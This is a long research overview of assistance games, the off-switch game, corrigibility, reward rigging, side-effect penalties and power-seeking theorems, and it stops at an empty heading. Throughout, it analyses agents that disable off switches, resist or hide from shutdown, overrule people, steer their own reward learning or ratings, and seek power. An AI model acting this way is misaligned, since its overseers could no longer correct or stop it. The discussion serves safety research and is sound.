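Researchers study the general form of this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a current version in which the two take turns and the robot updates its posterior after each of the person's actions.

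Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), treats the basic case of one person and one robot, known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Since the person wants the robot to do well, they have a reason to teach it, perhaps by exaggerating a detour round the seedlings to make the point obvious. The right inference from such a detour depends on what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. If the robot misjudges that, teaching can backfire. In one setting in the thesis, a person who uses actions purely as a code can teach the robot as efficiently as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes the actions differently.

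Developers usually train AI assistants by having people rate replies and rewarding the system for high ratings. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), this discourages clarifying questions, because the system is trying to produce a single reply that people will rate highly. In an assistance game the reward depends on what the user wanted, so a question that leads to a better result increases the later reward. According to the same paper, few developers have used assistance games because planning under uncertainty about rewards is computationally intractable in general, and because the assistant needs a model of how people will respond to it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) makes some progress on the planning problem, with efficient methods for a repeated game in which a person with private preferences sends a signal and the assistant responds.

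### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known assistance game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, and only the person knows U. The robot has three possible moves. It can act without permission, which includes disabling its off switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off for a payoff of 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

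A person who always chooses correctly lets the robot proceed only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. A robot deciding alone has to make one choice for all possible values of U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is worth

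μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution's cumulative probability and φ its density. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, this is about 1.40, compared with 1 for acting at once. Doubling the standard deviation raises the value of waiting to about 2.15 and leaves the value of acting at 1. So uncertainty does make this robot more deferential, even though it only maximises expected reward.

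The shortcut has the same structure. Compared with the known route, it is worth 4 or −26, with a mean of 1. Deferring to a reliable owner is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which exceeds that mean by 2.6, the same difference as before.

The result depends on the robot treating the switch as evidence. If a switch-off were as random as a lightning strike, waiting could never be better than the best choice the robot could make alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about a shutdown theorem that describes what an agent wants before anyone has objected. An attempt by people to stop an agent is a credible sign that continuing could end very badly. An agent that cares about human preferences may therefore want to continue until someone objects and then want to stop, while an agent that doesn't care about them has no such reason to stop.

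### When people make mistakes

The gain from deferring can be very small. Neth gives an example, adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, booking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

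Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the line is bad or she isn't being honest with herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The robot at the shortcut could tolerate an error rate of 42% when asking was free. Rob tolerates less error because he is confident and has little to lose from a bad booking.

Good's theorem still applies to Rob, who would be happy to hear Alice's answer. But deferring also means doing what she says, and the theorem, given its assumptions, guarantees only that an agent will listen. Neth calculates that at an error rate of 2%, hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of what she said, while deferring is worth slightly less.

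If Rob's beliefs are sensible, Rob may be right to overrule the human. But the off-switch game was appealing largely because designers wouldn't have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the robot would defer anyway. Neth objects that deference depends on the robot's prior, which is presumably just as hard to specify.

The kind of mistake also matters. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They found that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that the person judges correctly in each case. For the shortcut, if the owner wrongly forbids it with probability a and wrongly permits it with probability b, a free reply is worth

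2.6(1 − b) − 3.6a

An owner who approves every request has a = 0 and b = 1, so the reply is worth nothing. If the owner refuses every request, a = 1 and b = 0, and the robot scores 1 point less by deferring than by taking the shortcut.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. With normally distributed beliefs, the robot's gain from waiting is

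σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot proceed, π′ is how fast that probability rises as U increases, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track U. The second is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. Their example of the second term being larger is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to press a stop button.

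In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot less certain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer to a person but made it less useful to them. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty was exactly what its evidence justified, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order from a person in each of many rounds and decides whether to follow it. They proved that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person never makes a mistake. When the person was fallible, the robot in their simulations became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. This is an improvement according to the robot's model of the person, and if that model is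 right, the person benefits too.

### When the robot has private information

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may do best to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether the operating system is the old version or the new one. The assistant doesn't know this, but it can tell which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

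| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | 3 | −5 |
| New version running | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code scores 0. If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has, so the user's best policy is to say yes on the new version and no on the old version, which earns 1 on average. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking, since that can't go very wrong, and asks only about new code.

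Part of the problem is that the user can't see the code. Garber and colleagues show that if the robot can pass on everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person without any loss. But an AI system that reads millions of documents for somebody can hardly pass on everything. Giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, never lowers the best achievable score, but in some games it makes the robot defer less often.

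### An agent with nothing left to learn

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the most discussed objection to relying on uncertainty in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply to Russell's group at Berkeley from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky works.

Suppose an AI has three candidate reward functions, r₁, r₂ and r₃, and has been pursuing r₁ when it sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that r₁ is wrong, which leaves r₂ and r₃ equally likely. If a compromise between them would score 5 under either, and the programmers would score 6 under the right one with the AI off, the AI should let them switch it off. But if it could instead avoid being switched off, learn which candidate is right by studying people, and pursue that one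 for a score of 10, it would prefer to stay on. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

In the off-switch game, the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

Arbital considers making the AI believe that it can't find out which candidate is right. But the AI's reason to defer was that people's behaviour reflects the right candidate, which would also let it learn by watching them. If it believes that nothing could resolve its uncertainty, it has no reason to defer to people or use their advice.

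Rohin Shah, replying to Cohen, did not find this objection very compelling. He argued that if the AI's candidates include the truth and it interprets its evidence correctly, then by the time it stops deferring it knows what people want and acts on it. It would prevent people from shutting it down, but in Shah's words it would be "aligned but not corrigible", where "corrigible" means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. Shah thinks the real difficulty is meeting the two conditions. It seems hard to write down a set of candidates that is guaranteed to include the truth, and hard to specify how people's behaviour bears on each candidate, since that link is the designer's assumption, not a fact about the world.

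Arbital largely agrees about the conditions, accepting that designers could let the AI act on its own if they knew how to write a prior that reliably led to the right values. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an off switch is for. Shah's reply is convincing if the AI's learning works. But people usually want an off switch in case the learning fails, and an AI whose learning has failed stops deferring just as confidently as one whose learning has worked.

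### Candidates that leave out the truth

Carey (2017) worked through such a failure in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, so the robot calculates these values as 2 and 54. Its probabilities for θ are correct, but it prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice.

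In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the robot loses 50. This alone lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the game's maximum score, so the person would be better off without the robot. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, because switching off scores 0 and both of its candidates score higher. When Carey instead hard-coded the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person could score 0.9 on average. This advantage disappeared if the robot could find a route that avoided the switch.

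A robot in this position sees no reason to ask. In the second row of the earlier table, the shortcut was worth 10 or 7 and the reply was worth nothing. If the robot considers only those two values and the true value is −20, it will drive across without sending the photograph. An agent always judges the value of information by its own estimates, so the agents that most need an answer may see no point in asking.

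Astral Codex Ten gives the comic example of an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but which is unsure what that colour is.

Milli and colleagues found that how errors in the candidates affect obedience depends on the kind of error. Their robot scored actions by a list of features. If the list omitted features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features made the robot obey more, and it still did better than one that obeyed blindly. They recommend including too many features rather than too few.

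They also suggest a way for a robot to notice that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless. For each one, it works out which reward function would make that order most probable, and checks whether it would then have chosen the same action. With an adequate list it nearly always would, so frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing and the robot should keep obeying. In their simulations, this recovered much of what a robot with missing features would otherwise have lost. But the test can only detect missing features that affect the early orders, and the features that matter most may concern situations that haven't arisen yet.

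Carey would prefer safety to depend on something smaller than an entire prior, such as one verified piece of code that carries out shutdown orders. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach by ranking several reward functions in strict priority, so the agent considers its task only after satisfying the ones that protect shutdown. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the off-switch game is a special case. The AI's reason to ask comes from rewards it learns during training, not from built-in doubt about what people want. These designs give up the idea that a well-informed agent will defer of its own accord, but they also depend less on the agent's beliefs. That seems the better tradeoff while nobody knows how to guarantee that those beliefs are right.

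### Steering the answer

An agent whose reward depends on what it learns may try to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it asks the mother. It learns nothing from her answer, because it picked its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

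A learning process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change which reward function it expects to learn, on average. An agent with a riggable process may even accept a result that is certain to be worse under every reward function it is considering, in order to steer its learning toward one that is easier to satisfy.

Making the process unriggable isn't quite enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. A stronger condition, which they call uninfluenceable, rules this out. It requires the reward function to depend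 only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter. If the two parents always agree, for instance, asking either of them only reveals what was already true.

A robot that treats replies only as evidence has much less to gain from this trick. If one member of the household approves every request, that person's approval gives the robot no information, as the formula for mistaken replies showed. A robot has more reason to rig replies when the reply determines what it gets credit for, whether or not the reply is true. Training on human ratings can create this incentive, since a system may find it easier to change the rating than to do better work. Neth also raises the possibility that a proposal might change what Alice wants. A robot could then benefit from nudging her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and gathering evidence honestly would not prevent this,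 however much it gathered.

### Owners who have not made up their minds

The calculations so far assume that the owner has a settled view. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an agent in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has but always assumes that the person has one. It adds that these methods treat facts about what people do as instructions about what an AI should do, and that a reward function inferred in one environment may no longer apply once the AI has changed that environment.

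An owner who has never thought about wheel tracks might approve a photograph of them in the morning and be annoyed by the real tracks that evening. The owner had no earlier opinion for the reply to match, so it is unclear what it would mean for the reply to be wrong with probability e. A robot that treats the first reply as a report of a long-held preference will also stop asking too soon.

The robot could treat the breakfast reply as weak evidence of what the owner would think after seeing a few crossings, and then check again. That makes the calculation work again, because the robot still has something to learn, and it gives the robot a reason to describe the likely tracks before asking. But someone has to decide which of the owner's opinions counts. If it is the owner's opinion after a month of deliveries, the robot will have had a month to influence it.

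## Irreversible actions and keeping options open

An answer is useful to a robot only if the robot still has a choice to make when the answer arrives. Suppose a household robot finds an unfamiliar object while clearing a shelf. Discarding it is worth 5 today but 4 tomorrow, because the owner would get the space later. The robot thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the owner wants the object. Keeping it is worth 10 if the owner wants it and 0 otherwise.

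If the robot will know no more tomorrow than it knows today, waiting is worth 4. It could then discard the object for 4 or keep it for an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Discarding it now is better. But if the owner comes home tonight and identifies the object, the robot can make the right choice tomorrow, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4

and the object stays on the shelf.

The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting by 2.4. Economists call this increase quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for choices such as whether to develop wild land, and Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Hanemann (1989) points out in *Information and the concept of option value* that quasi-option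 value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The owner's return improves the robot's overall prospects by only 1.4, because without it the robot would have taken the 5.

The argument depends on irreversibility and a chance to learn, as well as uncertainty. Suppose the robot could fetch the object back from the bin tomorrow, but would lose the 5 it had gained and incur a further penalty of 1. Discarding now would be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6, so the robot should discard the object even though an answer is coming. Now suppose the robot can't retrieve the object, but the owner has only a 30% chance of coming home. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 6.4 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.72, and the robot should again discard the object.

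When some actions are irreversible, an agent has reason to prefer the one that leaves more options open, and sometimes that means acting now. If the unfamiliar object is a carton of milk on a warm day, leaving it alone may let it spoil, which can't be undone.

### When today's action adds to tomorrow's harm

In the shelf example, the robot's choice today affects tomorrow only through the options it leaves. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a harder case, in which people consume something that builds up over time and may be toxic. They consume c₁ now and c₂ later. A fraction δ of the earlier amount remains, and each unit of the total, δc₁ + c₂, does unknown damage x. Their later welfare is v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)), where v is a utility function. They learn more about x before choosing c₂.

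The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on c₁. People will be able to adjust their later consumption to the danger, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to hold back now. But because they will respond to the news, their later exposure also becomes more variable, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information justifies lower consumption today only if

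P ≥ 2A, where A = −v″/v′ and P = −v‴/v″

Here A is absolute risk aversion, and P is absolute prudence, which measures how strongly a future risk makes someone save. For utility functions with constant relative risk aversion ρ, A is ρ/w and P is (ρ + 1)/w at consumption level w, so the condition becomes ρ ≤ 1. When ρ is exactly 1, learning makes no difference unless irreversibility also limits later choices.

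The condition is sufficient for a standard family of utility functions, for small risks and for risks with two possible outcomes. In other cases, better information can raise or lower consumption. In a numerical example with ρ = 0.5, better information reduced present consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 if people could not remove the substance later. With ρ = 2 and removal possible, it increased present consumption. Published estimates of ρ range from 0.1 to 100, so we can't tell from them which case is typical.

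This limits what quasi-option value can justify. Suppose a robot scrubs a floor every day with an unfamiliar cleaner that may be wearing away the varnish. A laboratory will report on the cleaner next week, and the robot can scrub less then if the cleaner proves harmful. The coming report is not by itself a reason to scrub less today.

### Attainable utility preservation

These calculations need a probability and a value for each thing the owner might want. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a method that needs neither. The agent pursues the reward function it has, but receives a penalty for changing how well it could pursue others. If the designers later correct the reward function, the agent should still be able to do well on the corrected one.

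The method, attainable utility preservation, works as follows:

- The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one.
- For each auxiliary function i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most it could score under that function from then on if it takes action a in situation s.
- It compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the differences: penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.
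- It divides the penalty by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units don't matter, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts it from the reward for the task.

The table shows made-up numbers for the robot at the shelf, with two auxiliary functions.

| | Task reward | Attainable under function 1 | Attainable under function 2 | Penalty after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
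| Discard the object | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5/10 = 0.55 |
| Move it to another shelf | 0.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 0.2/10 = 0.02 |

With a weight of 0.67, the paper's default, discarding the object scores 0.63 and moving it scores 0.79, so the robot moves it. With a weight of 0.3, the robot discards it. The robot never considers whether the owner wants the object. Uncertainty about the task affects the robot's choice only through the weight, which loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward function might be.

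Discarding the object also raises the robot's attainable score under function 2 by 0.5, and the method penalises this gain as heavily as an equal loss. It does so because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from hiding to avoid shutdown. If a robot expects people to switch it off and does nothing, it can score almost nothing afterwards, so hiding raises its attainable scores.

The choice of baseline, the situation with which the agent compares its actions, also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, even the movement of a clock's hands counts as a change, so the agent may try to stop things that would have happened anyway. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt would keep being penalized while the vase stayed whole, so it might collect the reward and put the vase back. Turner and colleagues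 therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step. To detect delayed effects, their planning agents also simulate several further steps of inaction.

They tested these choices in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

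| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

A version that learned without planning ahead failed the off-switch test, because it missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

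Surprisingly, the auxiliary functions were random. Each gave every situation an arbitrary score between 0 and 1. The experiments normally used 30 of them, but five were enough. The average of many such functions is about 0.5 everywhere, so it would give an agent no guidance. The score an agent could attain under each function is more informative, because it depends on which situations the agent can still reach. A crate stuck in a corner makes some situations unreachable, which lowers the attainable score under many unrelated functions at once.

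The penalty weight, λ, must be chosen carefully. Reaching the goal ended each run, which reduced every attainable score to zero and made the scaled penalty exactly 1. Finishing the task was therefore worth 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earned points for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. The agent's single auxiliary reward function came from a neural network that had learned to compress views of the game, collected during random exploration, into one number.

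The table compares this agent with one trained by the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells in a static world | 28% | higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

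A simpler agent, penalised for any difference from the starting state, disturbed fewer green cells than the attainable-utility agent on two of the static tasks. But in the yellow-cell world, which changed by itself, the simpler agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

These results are encouraging but uneven. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used in training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. The results with four or eight auxiliary functions surprised the researchers, because more functions had helped in the gridworlds. A large enough penalty weight again stopped the agent from moving at all. The penalty shapes the policy the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still do damage while learning.

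### Future tasks and stolen sushi

A related method starts from a reason why side effects matter. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the reason is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase can't hold flowers. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks:

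extra reward = βD(s) Σ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability of future task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from situation s, and γ is a number slightly below 1. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. β sets the weight of future tasks. If γ is 0.9, a task two steps away contributes 0.81 before weighting, a task ten steps away contributes 0.35, and an impossible task contributes nothing.

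This is close to giving the agent explicit uncertainty about its task, except that it is unsure of its next task rather than its current one. In the experiments, every possible situation was equally likely to be the next goal, so an upside-down table counted as much as an upright one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning more realistic probabilities from people.

The extra reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. If someone is about to eat a piece of sushi, eating it will make every future task that involves the sushi impossible, so the agent can get more reward by taking it away. To prevent this, the method adds a hypothetical second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. It then uses the larger of the two agents' step counts. Once the person has eaten the sushi in the hypothetical world, the agent gains nothing by saving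 it. Krakovna and colleagues proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in environments without chance, though not in general.

In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld with a sushi belt, the agent without a baseline took the sushi, and the agent with one left it alone. Another test compared the future-task method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The agent had to push a box out of its way, and either direction made a return impossible. The reversibility reward therefore gave the agent no reason to prefer one direction, and it pushed the box into a corner. The future-task agent pushed the box to a place where it could still be moved. In a larger puzzle with three boxes, an approximate version of the method, the only practical one there, reduced side effects from 3 per run to about 1.

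They chose a baseline that runs from the start because comparing one step at a time can leave an agent with no reason to prevent damage that its earlier actions will cause. In their example, an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A step-by-step comparison penalizes the agent for opening the door, which it has to do anyway. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close it. Comparing the outcome with never having opened the door gives it a reason. But this kind of baseline also led the agent in Turner and colleagues' experiments to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

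*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) returns to the step-by-step baseline and penalises only negative effects, measured using imagined reward functions. The agent is therefore not penalised for becoming more capable, which is the same weakness the losses-only agent had in the off-switch test.

### Distance from a baseline

Armstrong's research proposal, *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, objects that all such penalties are "syntactic", meaning that they use a formula for how far the world has moved from a baseline, while people care about which changes are good. Armstrong compares two conveyor belts. One carries sushi towards someone who ordered it, and the agent should leave it alone. The other carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent should take it off and not put it back. In both cases the object will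 be gone if the agent does nothing. People want the sushi left and the vase saved because eating sushi is good and smashing a vase for no reason is bad, but the distance from the baseline doesn't reflect that difference.

A penalty for changing the usual state of affairs can even encourage harm. Armstrong mentions a highly capable AI surgeon that might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at its usual level.

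Armstrong instead proposes that the agent learn what usually happens. The agent would act in many simulated worlds where people are already doing fairly well, and learn that they often eat the sushi they order and seldom put precious vases on dangerous belts. Armstrong expects the resulting agent to be far too conservative at first, and plans to relax this while keeping as much of the protection as possible. Like the inference from an unbroken vase, this method would help little with objects and actions that are new to everyone.

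The objection seems right, but the penalties can still restrain an agent that has run out of evidence about people, because they require no knowledge of what people value. They do require a sensible default, and choosing one may already involve a judgement about values. For example, doing nothing is a reasonable default for a robot beside a shelf, but not for one carrying a pan of hot oil.

### Penalties for language-model agents

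Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language models. They replace the attainable scores with ratings from a panel of weaker models, and penalise an action by how much its ratings differ from those of a cautious baseline action. The weight changes after every step:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

where α is the rate of bad outcomes that the user will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 0.1 and α is 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The weight therefore stays level, on average, when one step in ten goes wrong.

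The test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its options. The results below are averages over ten runs of one game.

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
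| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

Rewards varied a good deal between runs, so the loosest target had no clear effect on reward, but stricter targets reduced it. In a separate coding test, the method also kept bad outcomes close to its targets, but the agent solved fewer problems than without the penalty.

The test supports tuning the weight automatically, which the earlier methods did not do. It provides less evidence about irreversible actions, because the weight rises only after a loss and the guarantee covers the long-run average. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. Their baseline was also the action with the fewest ethical violations, so somebody had in effect already supplied the values that Armstrong finds missing from these penalties.

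When developers can list the bad actions in advance, they can penalise them directly. *RLVP* (2026) does this for actions that software can check, such as running a destructive command. Agents trained with a penalty but no reward for completing the task failed every task in every run. *RLVP* recommends keeping the task reward as the main incentive and adding credit for doing things the right way.

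General penalties on side effects also depend on predicting those effects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Embodied Agents* that only five of 64 benchmarks for computer-using and robotic agents explicitly test whether an agent can predict what its actions will do.

### Gaining power while waiting

The robot that left the unfamiliar object on the shelf was keeping an option it already had. Similar reasoning can lead a robot to acquire new options, so uncertainty about its task can make it take more than it otherwise would. Suppose an owner will announce tomorrow which of four equally likely jobs the robot should do. Each job is worth 10 and needs a different tool. The robot has one of the four tools and can borrow the other three from a neighbour today for a total penalty of 1. It expects 2.5 without the extra tools and 9 with them, after the penalty, so it borrows all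 three. If it already knew the job, it would borrow at most one.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this in their 2022 work on agents that learn the true reward function after a delay. Suppose that at each step there is a fixed probability p that a person reveals it. Until then, the agent should behave as though it were certain of the reward function

(1 − p) × m(s) + p × E[Vᵣ(s)]

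while discounting the future more heavily. As before, m(s) is the mean reward in situation s, and Vᵣ(s) is the most the agent could score from there if it knew that r was correct, averaged over the candidates. The second term closely tracks what they call power, the agent's average ability to achieve whatever goal it might turn out to have.

If the mean reward is the same everywhere, as it is for an agent that knows almost nothing about its task, the agent's best policy is to maximise its power. People usually hope uncertainty will have the opposite effect. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might stop them from correcting it, or travel so far that they can't easily reach it. Knowing the goal doesn't remove this danger. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in a range of situations, most reward functions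 have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open and keeps it running.

The theorem allows for restraint if the agent's candidates reflect other people's interests. If the neighbour needs the tools, and borrowing them therefore carried an expected penalty above 7.5, the robot would leave them alone. But its restraint again depends on having roughly the right candidates and probabilities. The theorem also assumes the agent can't affect when the person reveals the answer, so it doesn't describe an agent that could hurry the person along or prevent a correction.

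Attainable utility preservation restrains this behaviour by penalising gains in what the agent could achieve. Borrowing three tools would greatly change what the robot could achieve, so the robot would be penalised even if nobody had thought about the neighbour. This penalty conflicts with the strategy the theorem supports, and it may make the agent less useful once it learns its task.

Turner and colleagues tested the trade-off in the crate and person gridworlds. They corrected each agent after ten steps, using 1,000 random reward functions as possible true goals. The penalised agent did better than an ordinary one on 78% of the goals in the crate world, but on only 49% in the person world. They also tried a penalty on gains in average ability that gave credit for losses, and it produced the same behaviour as the original penalty in both worlds. We therefore can't tell from these tests whether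 the original penalty worked by preserving options or by limiting power.

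## Measuring what the agent does not know about its task

The calculations for asking and waiting started from supplied probabilities. The delivery robot put the probability that the ground matters at 0.1, and it should switch to the known route once that probability passes about 0.13. If its evidence warrants 0.2 but it reports 0.1, it will drive across ground it should have avoided.

Real agents have to estimate such numbers. They can infer a posterior over possible tasks from what people do, compare the predictions of several models, measure how far a situation is from familiar ones, or use their confidence in their own outputs. Only the posterior measures task uncertainty directly, while the other methods measure things that often accompany it.

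### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers the posterior from a record of what an expert did in various situations. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard likelihood:

P(demonstrations | r) = Π [exp(βQᵣ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQᵣ(s, b))]

Π is the product over the demonstrated steps, and Σ is the sum over every action b the expert could have taken in situation s. Qᵣ(s, a) is the highest score the expert could expect under r after taking action a in s. β measures how reliably the expert picks the best action, and when β is zero the expert chooses at random.

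Suppose the robot's owner once carried a parcel and chose the known route over the other one. With β at 0.5, an owner who didn't care about the ground would choose it about 12% of the time, and an owner who did care would almost always choose it. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that the ground matters from 10% to 48%. With β at 0.1, which describes a much more erratic owner, the probability rises only to 20%.

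Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and Bajgar and colleagues note that some of this ambiguity would remain even with unlimited demonstrations. The formula only compares actions with one another, so adding the same amount to the value of every action in a situation doesn't change the predicted behaviour. Doubling all the rewards and halving β doesn't change it either, so demonstrations can't fix the scale of the rewards. This is a problem for an agent that plans with the mean reward, because its choice can depend on that scale. If the owner never had the option of the shortcut, the robot learns nothing about the ground, just as the coffee robot learned nothing about vases.

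Computing the posterior is also slow. To evaluate the formula for one candidate, an agent normally has to work out the best plan under that candidate, and older methods repeat this for a great many candidates. According to Bajgar and colleagues, these methods work only in small worlds or in continuous ones with a few dimensions. One faster method kept a single estimate of Q for each action, which made the posterior much too narrow.

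Their own method learns a distribution over the Q-values and works backwards to the rewards:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, b)]

where s′ is the next situation and γ discounts the future. This takes one step and no planning, although the method has to approximate the distributions with bell curves. It learned from expert play in two Atari games using only the pixels on the screen, a first for Bayesian methods of this kind. Bajgar and colleagues recommend also training it on situations the expert never visited, since the agent most needs a measure of its uncertainty there.

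### Disagreement and distance

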